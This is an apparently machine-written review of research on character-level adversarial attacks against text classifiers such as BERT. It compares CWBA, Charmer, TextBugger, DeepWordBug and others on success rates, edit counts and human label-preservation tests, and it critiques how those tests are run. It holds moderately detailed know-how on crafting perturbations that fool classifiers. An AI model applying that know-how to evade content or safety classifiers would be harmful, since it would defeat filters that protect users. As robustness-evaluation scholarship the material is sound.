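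ByT5 processes text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, rather than as images. It probably learned some look-alikes from web text in which people write "0" for "O". This is enough for it to separate legible words from illegible ones, but it is much worse than the best model at choosing the clearer of two versions.

Some of the remaining errors probably reflect disagreement among people. The best model's F1 was 0.960 where all three workers agreed and 0.850 where only two did.

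### Why a fixed similarity threshold is unreliable

Many visual attacks accept any altered text whose similarity to the original is above a threshold. The pixel method in the table works this way, with a threshold tuned on LEGIT's training data. About 14 percent of the test words it accepted were illegible, and it rejected about 17 percent of the legible ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the first error but increase the second.

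The threshold is also less accurate on heavily altered words, where an attacker needs it most. On words with more than 40 percent of their letters replaced, F1 fell from 0.845 to 0.583 for the pixel method, from 0.868 to 0.654 for untrained TrOCR similarity, and from 0.905 to 0.726 for the trained model. The trained model still scored highest. F1 also depends on how many of the words are legible, so the size of these drops does not reflect difficulty alone.

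One likely cause is that the pixel method computes the similarity of each letter to its substitute and averages over the word. If six letters of "problem" are unchanged and the seventh has a similarity of 0.3, the average is 0.9. The average is also 0.9 if all seven letters have a similarity of 0.9, but that word may be much easier to read. The average also doesn't account for position, although a wrong letter at the beginning of a word slows readers more than one in the middle. CWBA's visual penalty has no threshold, but it doesn't account for position either.

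Counting replaced letters does not reliably show whether a word is still legible. When the LEGIT researchers predicted legibility from that count and the altered word's distance from the original, the predictions agreed with their own judgements only 56.7 percent of the time. A learned score is a better filter, but about 9 percent of the words that the best one passed in the test were illegible.

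LEGIT's alterations only replace characters one for one, so the data don't cover the insertions, deletions and swaps that attacks also use. Every word appeared alone and in a single font. People can often work out a word from the rest of the sentence, so the judgements probably understate how readable the same alterations would be in context.

The workers also never had to write down the word they read. Someone who sees "ban" will call it legible, even if the original was "man". The researchers left out words of fewer than four letters to make such cases rarer, so LEGIT contains no data on words like "not", "bad" or "fun". VIPER's test is stronger in this respect, because people had to reproduce the original sentence, but it had only six readers.

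### Legible words and the label

An altered word can be legible and still change the label, as when "not funny" becomes "now funny". A legibility model that compares the altered word with the original might reject "now", but a reader who sees only the altered review has no reason to suspect a change.

Conversely, a text can keep its label when one of its words becomes unreadable. Readers will know that a review calling a film "enjoyable", "great" and "nice" is positive even if they can't read one of those words. Much heavier changes can also leave the label intact. *VertAttack* (2024) rearranges text so that people have to read some words vertically. The researchers asked crowdworkers to label 100 film reviews altered in this way, without instructions on how to read them. The majority answer was right for 77 percent of the altered reviews, compared with 81 percent of the originals.

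The effect of one unreadable word depends on its role in the sentence. If "not" is unreadable in "The film is not funny", the other words don't show whether it was "not" or "very". Attacks are more likely than random typos to cause this kind of loss, because they target the words that most influence the classifier, and in a film review these are often the words that show a reader whether the critic liked the film.

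## Do people give the altered text its original label?

Several teams have had people label texts altered by character attacks. In two tests, the attack barely changed how readers labeled the texts, but in another, people's ratings matched the original label for only about half of the altered film reviews. Differences in how the teams ran their tests probably explain much of the gap.

### How to run a fair test

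The judges shouldn't know which texts an attack has altered. Someone who has just read "The film is not funny" may recognize "The film is now funny" as an altered copy and label it as they would the original. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, and had two judges label a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences. Shuffling hides which sentences were altered, but a judge can still see both versions of the same sentence. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy avoided this in their survey of 378 people, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). Each participant labelled five altered texts mixed with five originals that were not the sources of the altered ones.

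People's labels for the original texts also provide a baseline, because people often disagree with a dataset's labels even when the text is unaltered. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, asked crowdworkers for the sentiment of 50 unaltered reviews. The answers matched the dataset's label 86 percent of the time and contradicted it 6 percent of the time; the rest were "cannot tell". If people give 80 percent of altered reviews their original label, the attack has lowered agreement by 6 points from that baseline, not by the 20 points one would get by assuming full agreement on the unaltered reviews.

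Each text needs several judges, since any one of them may be careless. Xu and colleagues also mixed in questions they had already answered, and excluded workers who got fewer than 80 percent of these right.

Researchers should ask judges separately about the label, the meaning and whether the changes are noticeable. Judges should see only one version of the text when they choose a label or mark suspicious words. They need both versions side by side to decide whether the meaning has changed, so this question should come last. Dyrmishi and colleagues followed this order.

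Keeping a text's label is different from keeping its meaning. Changing "3,000 workers" to "3,080" in a news story alters a fact but not the topic. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* describes a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label.

The wording of the question can also affect the answers. People asked whether two sentences are "similar" may say yes to "not funny" and "now funny" because only one letter differs. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* recommends asking whether the change preserves the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and accepting an altered text only if its average score is at least 4. With this wording, TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of another word-replacement attack averaged 2.70.

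Similarity ratings need a baseline as well. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) had workers rate pairs of identical texts, and suggests that people find it harder to tell whether two long texts are identical.

### HotFlip and TextBugger

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on 600 AG News stories, 150 from each topic, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. They altered half so that the classifier mislabelled them. At least three crowdworkers then labelled each story. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49 percent on the unaltered stories and 85.71 percent on the altered ones.

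A median may not reflect a minority of workers who found the altered stories much harder. The two halves also contained different stories, so one half may have been easier. If each story counts as one independent answer, the 95 percent margin of error on the drop is about 5.4 points. The result is consistent with anything from no effect to a loss of about 7 points, but a large loss is unlikely. HotFlip changes only about 4 percent of characters and avoids creating real words, which probably helps readers.

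Li and colleagues tested TextBugger on 500 original and 500 altered texts, drawn from film reviews and online comments. They collected three answers per text and let each person label at most 20 texts. 297 people gave 3,177 valid answers, which matched the original label for 95.5 percent of the originals and 94.9 percent of the altered texts. The same rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 2.6 points for this 0.6-point drop. For both kinds of text, almost all the wrong answers came from a few ambiguously worded texts.

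The participants also marked suspicious words, and found 30.1 percent of TextBugger's changes, compared with 38.0 percent of the mistakes already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest to spot, followed by character replacements. They noticed a zero in place of an "o" but seldom a "1" in place of an "l". The participants labelled the texts and looked for errors in the same session, so they may have read more carefully than people normally do.

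This is good evidence that TextBugger's changes rarely alter the label readers give a text. But some of those changes replace whole words with similar ones, and Li and colleagues did not report labelling accuracy separately for texts with only character changes.

### CWBA

Liu and colleagues chose 100 texts from each of four datasets and asked three people to label the original and altered versions. The same people then tried to find the altered words and correct their spelling. In two of the datasets, ATIS and SNIPS, the task is to label single words in short requests, so the figures for those two are probably F1 scores rather than accuracies.

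| Dataset | Originals | Altered texts | Drop in points | Altered words identified | Altered words corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.3 | 80.8 | 9.5 | 93.4% | 82.4% |
| Yelp | 91.2 | 82.2 | 9.0 | 92.4% | 83.1% |
| SNIPS | 96.3 | 92.1 | 4.2 | 97.8% | 90.5% |
| ATIS | 97.2 | 94.5 | 2.7 | 99.1% | 93.3% |

People still labelled most of the altered texts correctly, and Liu and colleagues conclude from this that their examples preserve the label. But the error rate roughly doubled on every dataset, rising from 9.7 to 19.2 percent on AG News. Ebrahimi and colleagues found a much smaller effect with HotFlip on the same dataset, though the two studies used different judges and target classifiers. The number of edits may explain part of the larger effect. CWBA makes about 17 edits per AG News story but only about two per labelled word on ATIS, where people's accuracy fell much less.

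CWBA's changes are also easy to see. On AG News, the judges identified 93.4 percent of the altered words, while TextBugger's readers found only 30.1 percent of its changes. The comparison is loose because CWBA's judges knew they were looking for altered words. If the 93.4 percent identified and the 82.4 percent restored are both shares of all altered words, the judges could restore about 88 percent of the words they noticed.

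Liu and colleagues attribute the lower figures on the longer texts to their having more edits. That explanation makes sense for correcting words, but a heavily edited word should be easier to notice. A more likely reason is that people overlook some of the altered words in a long text.

Liu and colleagues call the third dataset DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia articles, in the text but Yelp in the table. They also do not say whether they picked the 100 texts at random, whether the judges knew which texts were altered, or whether each judge saw both versions. If the judges labelled the originals first, they could have remembered the stories, and the real drop would be larger than reported.

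It's also unclear how Liu and colleagues combined the three judges' answers into one figure of 80.8 percent. A majority vote on 100 texts would give a whole percentage. Counting all 300 answers separately couldn't give 80.8 percent either, because 242 correct answers would be 80.7 percent and 243 would be 81.0 percent. Some answers may be missing, or Liu and colleagues may have calculated the average in another way.

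They also trained classifiers on altered texts with the original labels, and took the resulting gain in robustness as a sign that the labels were still right. But a classifier can also learn wrong labels, such as "negative" for "The film is now funny", and it will then look more robust to that edit, so only the human test directly addresses whether the labels still hold.

### How certain is the drop on AG News?

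If the 100 originals and the 100 altered stories were independent samples, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference would be

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of texts in each group. With accuracies of 0.903 and 0.808 and n = 100, the margin is about 9.7 points. The measured drop is 9.5 points, so the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 19 points. If the three judges had instead supplied 300 independent judgements for each version, the margin would be about 5.6 points, and the range would run from about 4 to 15 points.

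Neither assumption fits. The altered stories are versions of the originals, so a story that is hard to classify is probably hard in both versions, and this makes the comparison more precise than one between unrelated stories. The calculation needs the number of stories that people got right before the attack and wrong after it (call this b), and the number that went the other way (c). For n pairs,

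margin = 1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n ) ÷ n

Suppose a majority of judges labelled 90 of 100 original stories correctly, but only 81 of the altered versions. If 10 stories went from right to wrong and 1 went from wrong to right, the 9-point drop has a margin of error of 6.3 points. If 15 went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, the drop is the same but the margin is 8.8 points. Liu and colleagues do not report how many stories changed in each direction, so nobody can calculate the margin for their data.

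The 300 answers are also not independent, because three people reading the same story tend to agree. If the correlation between their answers were 0.5, the 300 answers would give about as much information as 150 independent ones. The margin of error would be 7.9 points instead of 5.6, before accounting for the pairing.

Using more stories would not make up for having only three judges. If two judges each labelled 91 percent of the altered stories correctly and the third only 60 percent, the average would be 80.7 percent, almost exactly the reported figure, and the drop would come from one person. Li and colleagues guarded against this by using 297 people.

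Even so, the drop is probably real. The decline on Yelp is almost the same, at 9.0 points. If all the texts are independent and each counts once, the average drop over the two datasets is 9.25 points, with a margin of error of about 6.7, so the interval excludes zero. The evidence therefore supports the claim that most of CWBA's altered texts keep their label, but not that the attack leaves human labelling unaffected.

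### Why did TCAB find so many lost labels?

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.5 million texts altered by twelve attacks. Each text had fooled BERT or one of two similar models. Five crowdworkers rated each of 5,581 of these texts from 1 to 5. For reviews and tweets, 5 meant strongly positive, and for online comments it meant strongly toxic. A text counted as keeping its label if its median rating was on the same side of 3 as the original label.

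By this measure, 67.6 percent of the texts kept their label. The share was about 81 percent on each of the three sets of abusive comments, but 50.7 percent on SST-2, 52.4 percent on IMDB film reviews and 48.3 percent on tweets about climate change. The table shows the results for four attacks that mainly misspell words and three that replace whole words. Its last column gives the average for the three sets of abusive comments.

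| Attack | What it changes | SST-2 | IMDB | Climate tweets | Abusive comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 58% | 80% | 48% | 85% |
| Pruthi | Characters | 61% | 50% | 57% | 80% |
| TextBugger (TextAttack version) | Characters | 67% | 56% | 54% | 84% |
| VIPER | Characters | 54% | 35% | 53% | 83% |
| BAE | Words | 31% | 45% | 48% | 77% |
| PSO | Words | 52% | 49% | 52% | 77% |
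| TextFooler | Words | 43% | 41% | 54% | 79% |

(The Pruthi attack is named after the researcher who led its development. TCAB also includes HotFlip, but the constraints listed for that version, such as similar word embeddings and matching parts of speech, belong to the variant that replaces whole words.)

On average, people gave the original label more often after character attacks than after these word attacks on every dataset, although the difference on the climate tweets is only about 2 points. Most comparisons between two attacks on one dataset are uncertain, because each figure rests on about 90 texts, with a margin of error of about 10 points, or on 45 texts for IMDB, with a margin of about 15. However, the gap between DeepWordBug and VIPER on IMDB is too large to be chance. VIPER probably alters far more of each review.

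The low figures for sentiment are surprising. In one TCAB review, the writer is "nevertheless dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". DeepWordBug changed three words, including "dissatisfied", which became "dissatAsfied", and the classifier's label switched to positive. It's hard to see why a reader would also label the altered review positive.

The answer depends partly on how Asthana and colleagues treated neutral ratings. If five workers rate a positive review 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the median is 3 and the label counts as lost, although nobody called the review negative. If they rate it 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4, the median is 4 and the label counts as kept, although two workers disagreed with it. Tweets that were originally neutral kept their label only if the median was exactly 3.

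A neutral answer arguably counts against the attack, because the label is no longer clear, but it differs from an answer that reverses the label. Xu and colleagues separated the two by offering "cannot tell" as an option. For the word-replacement version of HotFlip, in the stronger of their two settings, 57 percent of answers gave the original sentiment, 27 percent gave the opposite one and 15 percent were "cannot tell".

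A bigger problem is that the workers rated only altered texts, so nobody knows how often they would have matched the labels of the unaltered ones. SST-2 includes short phrases cut from longer sentences, and many of these may seem neutral on their own. If the unaltered phrases had kept their label 75 percent of the time under the same rule, DeepWordBug's 58 percent would be a loss of 17 points instead of 42.

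Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments in the abusive-comment datasets, so a worker could score 100 percent by rating every comment as toxic, compared with only about 50 percent by rating every film review as positive. The gap between 81 percent and about 50 percent may therefore reflect the design of the test as well as the attacks.

The climate figures are also inconsistent. The results for the twelve attacks average about 53 percent, but the reported total is 48.3 percent, even though each attack contributed about the same number of tweets.

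### The same attacks under a different test

Dyrmishi and colleagues studied nine attacks that replace words, five of which are also in TCAB. They excluded character attacks because people notice them easily and spell-checkers can reverse them. Participants had to choose between positive and negative. They gave the correct label to 88.78 percent of the originals and 71.86 percent of the altered texts, a drop of about 17 points.

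Texts altered by the five attacks common to both studies kept their original label more often in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study than in TCAB's film reviews. TextFooler's texts kept their label 85.9 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent on SST-2 and 41 percent on IMDB. BAE's texts did so 55.4 percent of the time, compared with 31 and 45 percent. The two studies attacked different models and used different texts, and Dyrmishi and colleagues included Yelp reviews and limited texts to 50 words. Still, TextFooler's gap of more than 40 points suggests that TCAB's scoring rule and workers account for much of its low figure. TCAB therefore doesn't show that misspellings reverse the sentiment of half of all reviews.

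The 17-point drop for word replacements is much larger than the drops for HotFlip and TextBugger, and larger than CWBA's drop of 9 or 10 points on full texts. This is expected because a reader can correct a misspelling but cannot recover a word that the attack has replaced. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* states that character changes preserve meaning as long as readers can correct them.

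Word replacements are noticeable too. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3 percent of the changed texts, compared with 21.4 percent of the originals. They were more likely to suspect a text when they saw no grammatical errors in it.

### Why sentence similarity is a poor substitute

Human tests are slow and expensive, so many attacks rely on an encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into a vector. The attack accepts an altered text only if its vector a is close enough to the original's vector b, usually by cosine similarity:

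similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose an encoder places "This movie is so good" at (3, 1), "This movie is so bad" at (3, 0.5) and "This movie is so g0od" at (1, 2). The first sentence has a similarity of 0.99 with the second and 0.71 with the third. With a threshold of 0.9, the attack would accept the sentence with the opposite meaning and reject the harmless typo.

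Both kinds of error have plausible causes. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) explains the first. Many encoders learn mainly by predicting words or sentences from context. "Good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts, so they get similar vectors even though they are opposites.

The second error arises because the encoder also has to process the misspelling, and may split "g0od" into unfamiliar pieces, just as the target classifier does. In one comparison by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, Charmer's altered texts averaged only 1.55 character edits from the originals, with an average similarity of 0.86. TextFooler's texts were 7.42 edits away, because it replaces whole words, yet their similarity was 0.88. Readers can usually undo one or two typos, so if typos score no higher than replaced words, the score probably partly reflects how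 misspellings disrupt the encoder.

Raising the threshold reduces the first error but increases the second. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds and added a grammar checker. People found that the new texts preserved meaning better, but the attack's success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20 percent. The same filter would be a bad choice for character attacks, because a checker that flags misspellings would reject almost all their output.

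Herel and colleagues propose a different encoder, which averages the vectors of seven classifiers trained on labelled data so that sentences with opposite labels end up further apart. This addresses the problem with opposites, but the classifiers use fastText, and Li and colleagues fooled a fastText classifier with TextBugger. The encoder may therefore be sensitive to the same misspellings.

### Can another model act as the judge?

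Another model could also check whether the altered text keeps its original label. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) used a simple version of this check in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. They trained one model to write paraphrases that fool a classifier and used a second to estimate the probability that each paraphrase contradicted the original. They rejected any paraphrase with a contradiction probability of 20 percent or more, and also required a sentence similarity of at least 0.8.

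People then read a small sample of altered financial news that had passed these checks. They judged that only 59 percent of the paraphrases kept their original label, compared with 50 percent for the strongest competing attack, which had to pass the same checks. All the paraphrases the model produced before it was trained to fool the classifier kept their label. Roth and colleagues caution that such percentages vary widely between papers because there is no standard way to run the test, but these three come from the same evaluation.

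An attack tries many texts and keeps one that passes the check and fools the classifier. Even if the check rarely makes mistakes on ordinary text, the search can find those mistakes and concentrate on them. The check's accuracy on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on adversarial examples. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem with a BERT model trained to recognize acceptable sentences, which rated scrambled strings of words as very acceptable.

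A large language model can follow the same labelling instructions as a crowdworker and is likely to be a much better judge than these older models. But a typo that misleads the target classifier might also mislead the judge, making a valid attack appear to have changed the label. The judge might also work out a badly damaged word that most people could not read, and so accept an attack that fails with human readers.

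Anyone who uses such a judge should first compare its labels with people's on altered texts, and check separately how well it recognizes kept and lost labels. Suppose people keep the label on 80 of 100 altered texts. A judge that always outputs "kept" matches them on 80 percent of the texts but finds none of the 20 lost labels, so overall agreement alone would make it look fairly good.

### Correcting the success rate

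Human results make it possible to remove texts whose correct label has changed from the success rate:

valid success rate = attack success rate × share of successful attacks that keep their label

Suppose an attack fools the model on 90 of 100 texts, and people give 80 percent of those 90 altered texts their original label. Then the attack is valid on 72 of the 100 texts. People no longer give the remaining 18 of the 90 their original label.

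Herel and colleagues use a similar correction, which they call the real attack success rate. Five people rate from 1 to 4 whether the altered text has the same meaning as the original, and an example counts only if its average rating is at least 2.5. Herel and colleagues found that up to 70 percent of the examples from the word-replacement attacks they tested should be discarded. Because the raters judge meaning rather than the label, this method can also exclude texts that people would still label correctly.

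Counting only the successful attacks where readers still give the text its original label can change which attack looks stronger. If an attack fools the model 97 percent of the time but readers keep the original label for only 80 percent of those texts, its valid success rate is 77.6 percent. An attack that fools the model 80 percent of the time, with readers keeping the label for 98 percent of those texts, has a slightly higher rate of 78.4 percent.

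For CWBA on AG News, the success rate was about 96.6 percent and people labelled 80.8 percent of the altered stories correctly, which gives a valid success rate of about 78 percent. This is probably too low, because people also mislabelled 9.7 percent of the originals. Dividing 80.8 by the 90.3 percent of originals they labelled correctly gives an adjusted share of 89.5 percent and a valid success rate of about 86 percent. The adjustment assumes that the attack rarely turns a wrong human answer into a right one. A better method would be to drop the stories whose originals people mislabel and count how many of the others keep their label, but that again requires the answers for each story.

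## How do the attacks compare in success, edits and cost?

The valid success rate for CWBA was calculated from the 96.6 percent success rate reported by the team that developed the attack. Two years later, Abad Rocamora and colleagues reran CWBA on AG News and got 86.7 percent. For GBDA, their figure differs from the original by about 55 points.

### CWBA in its developers' own tests

The table gives the results that Liu and colleagues reported for BERT on AG News, with accuracies converted into success rates.

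| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Success rate | Edits per story | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWBA | 3.2% | 96.6% | 17.3 | 6.1 |
| DeepWordBug | 23.7% | 75.1% | 23.4 | 319 |
| GBDA | 3.5% | 96.3% | 76.3 | 5.8 |

CWBA and GBDA fooled BERT about equally often, but GBDA made more than four times as many edits because it replaces whole words. DeepWordBug is the fairer comparison for CWBA because both change characters.

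On the three other datasets of whole texts, CWBA cut accuracy to between 4.0 and 6.9 percent and DeepWordBug to between 19.4 and 28.4 percent. On reviews, though, CWBA made only slightly fewer edits than DeepWordBug, averaging 18.5 compared with 19.8 on Yelp and 23.4 compared with 24.5 on IMDB.

Liu and colleagues also attacked models that find names in sentences. On the CoNLL-2003 dataset, CWBA changed the predicted label of 87.5 percent of names with 2.9 edits per name, and F1 fell from 93.2 to 14.4. DeepWordBug changed 62.3 percent of the labels with 7.5 edits per name, and the visual attack from Zéroe, a collection of black-box character attacks, changed 66.5 percent with 7.1. On OntoNotes, a second dataset of labeled names, CWBA changed 96.2 percent of the labels with 2.1 edits per name.

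Other transformers resisted CWBA little better than BERT did. On AG News, the attack's success rate was 97.0 percent against ALBERT, 95.1 percent against XLNet and 92.1 percent against RoBERTa.

### The same attacks run side by side

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with nine earlier attacks, using 1,000 AG News stories and 872 SST-2 sentences. They used BERT models from the TextAttack library and ran the comparison on one A100 graphics processor. The table lists the attacks that change characters, plus GBDA.

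| Attack | AG News success | Edits | Seconds | SST-2 success | Edits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 98.51% | 3.68 | 8.74 | 100% | 1.47 | 1.27 |
| Charmer, fast version | 95.86% | 4.85 | 3.12 | 100% | 1.74 | 0.34 |
| Pruthi | 90.02% | 6.25 | 49.47 | 90.94% | 2.22 | 4.86 |
| CWBA | 86.72% | 15.71 | 174.15 | 72.92% | 8.55 | 33.81 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.51% | 11.75 | 0.81 | 81.39% | 3.74 | 0.22 |
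| TextBugger | 50.85% | 19.79 | 1.53 | 68.49% | 5.97 | 1.75 |
| GBDA | 42.09% | 17.76 | 13.86 | 83.37% | 12.20 | 9.32 |

On AG News, Charmer succeeded more often than CWBA with less than a quarter of the edits and a twentieth of the time. CWBA beat DeepWordBug there by 26 points, but on SST-2 it succeeded less often than DeepWordBug and made more than twice as many edits. The gap in success on SST-2 was larger against RoBERTa, where CWBA fooled the model on 49.8 percent of sentences and DeepWordBug on 84.3 percent. Liu and colleagues did not test SST-2, so this doesn't contradict their results, but CWBA's advantage over DeepWordBug does not hold on every dataset.

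The attacks made different changes to an AG News story about pension fears at a firm called Turner Newall, which BERT had correctly labelled Business. Charmer changed the letter "N" to "E" and "after" to ":fter", and BERT changed its label to Sci/Tech. CWBA got the same wrong label by altering eleven words, including "disappointed", which became "disaxacalanted". DeepWordBug misspelled four words but did not change the label. GBDA replaced "firm" with "knesset", the name of Israel's parliament, and BERT labelled the story World.

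The edits Charmer makes most often are mainly insertions of punctuation marks or symbols. On AG News, its edits tend to fall near the beginning of the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest this is because the model relies heavily on the headline, which usually comes first.

The comparison somewhat favored Charmer. Its developers ran the test and had tuned its number of candidate slots on BERT and SST-2, but they left the other attacks at their default settings. Better settings might have helped CWBA, but it would have to make 75% fewer edits to match Charmer.

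The average number of edits can also make a weak attack look better than it is, because the average excludes hard texts on which the attack fails. Abad Rocamora and colleagues noticed this on RTE, a small dataset of sentence pairs, where the fast version of Charmer averaged fewer edits than the full version but succeeded less often. On AG News and SST-2, this puts Charmer at a disadvantage, because its average includes hard texts on which other attacks fail.

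### Why did GBDA's success rate fall so far?

Guo and colleagues reported that GBDA cut BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1 to 2.5 percent, a success rate of 97.4 percent. Hou and colleagues, who tested GBDA for comparison with TextGrad, found a success rate of 70.28 percent, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues later found 42.09 percent. Reported success rates also differ widely for other attacks that replace words.

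| Attack on AG News | Guo and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 97.4% | 70.3% | 42.1% |
| BERT-Attack | 88.9% | 62.4% | 29.9% |
| BAE | 86.3% | 68.0% | 17.1% |
| TextFooler | 86.8% | 59.4% | 79.0% |

The target model probably doesn't explain the gap between the first and last columns, because both teams took their BERT model from TextAttack. Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 random stories and Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked the first 1,000, but with samples this large, chance should account for only a few points of the gap.

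Re-tokenization is an unlikely cause as well, since Guo and colleagues' figure already includes its effect.

Guo and colleagues used separate data to choose GBDA's margin κ (3, 5 or 10) and the weight of its penalty for changes in meaning (20 to 200), while Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the defaults. A heavy penalty keeps GBDA's changes small, and when Guo and colleagues increased the penalty in a test on other models, the attack needed more tries to lower accuracy to the same level.

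The later test seems to have used a version of GBDA that changes much less text. Its altered stories averaged 17.8 edits, compared with 76.3 when Liu and colleagues ran the attack. If replacing a word takes about six edits, that is three words instead of thirteen. The altered stories were also closer to the originals, with a sentence similarity of 0.93 compared with 0.82 in Guo and colleagues' test. Some of this difference may arise because the later average includes only the easier stories.

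The results for BERT-Attack and BAE fit the same explanation. Between Liu and colleagues' paper and the later test, BERT-Attack's edits per story fell from 83.4 to 20.7 and BAE's from 65.2 to 15.1, and both attacks' success rates fell sharply. TextFooler's edits fell less, from 97.5 to 53.2, and its success rate also fell less. GBDA can therefore probably fool BERT on nearly every story if it may replace many words, but on fewer than half if it may replace only a few. This is a conjecture, because neither team varied the penalty in a direct attack on the same BERT model.

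The number of samples could also matter, because GBDA had up to 100 tries per story in Guo and colleagues' test. If each try had a 2 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed about 87 percent of the time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues don't say how many texts they sampled, so we can't tell from their paper whether this contributed. They also report a success rate of 46.71 percent for the same attack and dataset in another table, without explaining the difference.

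The lower figures in Hou and colleagues' test may have a simpler cause. They trained their own BERT models and let the attacks change at most 25 percent of the words. On SST-2, raising such a limit from 5 to 30 percent increased TextFooler's success rate from 14.6 to 86.7 percent.

For BERT-Attack, BAE and TextFooler, Liu and colleagues report exactly the same accuracies and query counts as Guo and colleagues on all three datasets that both papers cover. Liu and colleagues probably copied these figures, so the match does not confirm them. Their accuracies for GBDA differ from the original ones on three of four datasets, which suggests that they ran that attack themselves. If so, their 96.3 percent on AG News is some independent support for GBDA's high success rate.

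### The smaller gaps for CWBA and DeepWordBug

CWBA's success rate on AG News was 9.9 percentage points lower in the later test than in its developers' test, and DeepWordBug's was 14.6 points lower. The later CWBA figure is based on about 950 correctly classified stories and has a margin of error of about 2 points, so chance alone can't explain CWBA's drop.

Liu and colleagues say they trained their target models themselves. However, their clean accuracies match those of Guo and colleagues to the decimal on all four shared datasets, and three of the models Guo and colleagues used came from TextAttack. The two tests of CWBA may therefore have used the same BERT.

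DeepWordBug made about half as many edits in the later test (11.75, down from 23.4), so a stricter edit limit could explain its lower success. CWBA's edits fell only from 17.3 to 15.7, so its drop in success must have another cause, possibly a difference in the code or in the number of texts it sampled. No published test shows which explanation is correct.

Results can be much more consistent when teams use the same software. Asthana and colleagues, who built the TCAB collection of altered texts, ran many of the same attacks through TextAttack. The next table shows their average success rates against BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on SST-2 beside Abad Rocamora and colleagues' results for BERT.

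| Attack on SST-2 | Asthana and colleagues | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 79% | 81% |
| TextBugger | 68% | 68% |
| TextFooler | 94% | 95% |
| BAE | 68% | 66% |
| Pruthi | 59% | 91% |

The first four attacks differ by no more than about 2 points, but the Pruthi attack differs by 32. Asthana and colleagues stopped every attack after 500 queries, and the Pruthi attack can easily use these up because it tests possible character changes across the text before each edit. That may explain the larger gap, although the two teams may also have allowed different numbers of edits.

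### What a query count leaves out

In Liu and colleagues' table, DeepWordBug needs 319 queries per story, about 52 times as many as CWBA, which needs 6.1. But in the later test, CWBA took about 215 times as long as DeepWordBug.

The query count leaves out most of CWBA's computation. Each attempt on a whole text takes up to 300 gradient steps, so if 6.1 is roughly the number of attempts, a typical story takes up to about 1,800 steps. DeepWordBug's 319 queries need no backward pass, so each takes much less time than a gradient step.

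Liu and colleagues don't explain exactly what they count as a query. They can't be counting only attempts, because CWBA makes at most two attempts when it attacks single-word labels, yet it averaged 3.0 queries on CoNLL-2003. The estimate of 1,800 steps is therefore rough, but even a success on the first attempt can take 300 steps.

GBDA's count of 5.8 queries is also misleading because it excludes the attack's 100 gradient steps. Guo and colleagues put its total running time at about 20 seconds per text.

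Running times are a better measure of computation, but they also vary between tests. On SST-2, Hou and colleagues measured 3.65 seconds for TextGrad and 11.44 for GBDA, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues found TextGrad slower, at 19.94 seconds to GBDA's 9.32. CWBA's time also varied from story to story, with an average of 174 seconds and a standard deviation of 131.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can run many texts at once and cares mostly about time. The number of queries matters more when attacking a remote classifier, because the attacker may have to pay for each query or stay below a limit. Charmer needs many queries. The Turner Newall story has about 160 characters, so for each edit Charmer needs about 320 queries to test its slots and another 1,660 to try characters in the best 20. Its two edits would therefore take about 4,000 queries. The fast version would need about 400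 per edit.

### How results vary with the dataset and the length of the text

Asthana and colleagues tested the same attacks on SST-2, tweets about climate change and the much longer film reviews in IMDB. Their results for character attacks, averaged over the three target models, include two versions of TextBugger, one from the TextAttack library and one from a similar library, OpenAttack.

| Attack | Climate tweets | SST-2 | IMDB |
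|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 86% | 79% | 74% |
| TextBugger (TextAttack) | 74% | 68% | 57% |
| TextBugger (OpenAttack) | 81% | 65% | 79% |
| Pruthi | 43% | 59% | 19% |
| VIPER | 62% | 63% | 88% |

DeepWordBug's success rate differs by 12 percentage points between these datasets, and it reached 99 percent on comments from news sites. An attack's success rate therefore means little without the dataset it was measured on.

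The two versions of TextBugger differ by 22 points on IMDB. They ran on different numbers of reviews, so differences in the software may not explain the whole gap, but an attack's name alone clearly does not determine its results.

DeepWordBug succeeded on most texts of fewer than 500 words, but DeepWordBug, TextBugger, BAE and TextFooler all failed on texts of more than 1,000 words. A likely reason is the cap of 500 queries. An attack that ranks words by removing them one at a time needs at least 1,000 queries for such a text, so it reaches the cap before it finishes the ranking.

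VIPER does not rank words, which may be why it did best on the long reviews. But its 88 percent success rate includes every review that fooled a model, whether or not people would still give it the original label.

Attacks that changed more of the text did not reliably produce more successful examples. DeepWordBug produced the most of any attack in the collection, though it altered about 20 percent of the words on average.

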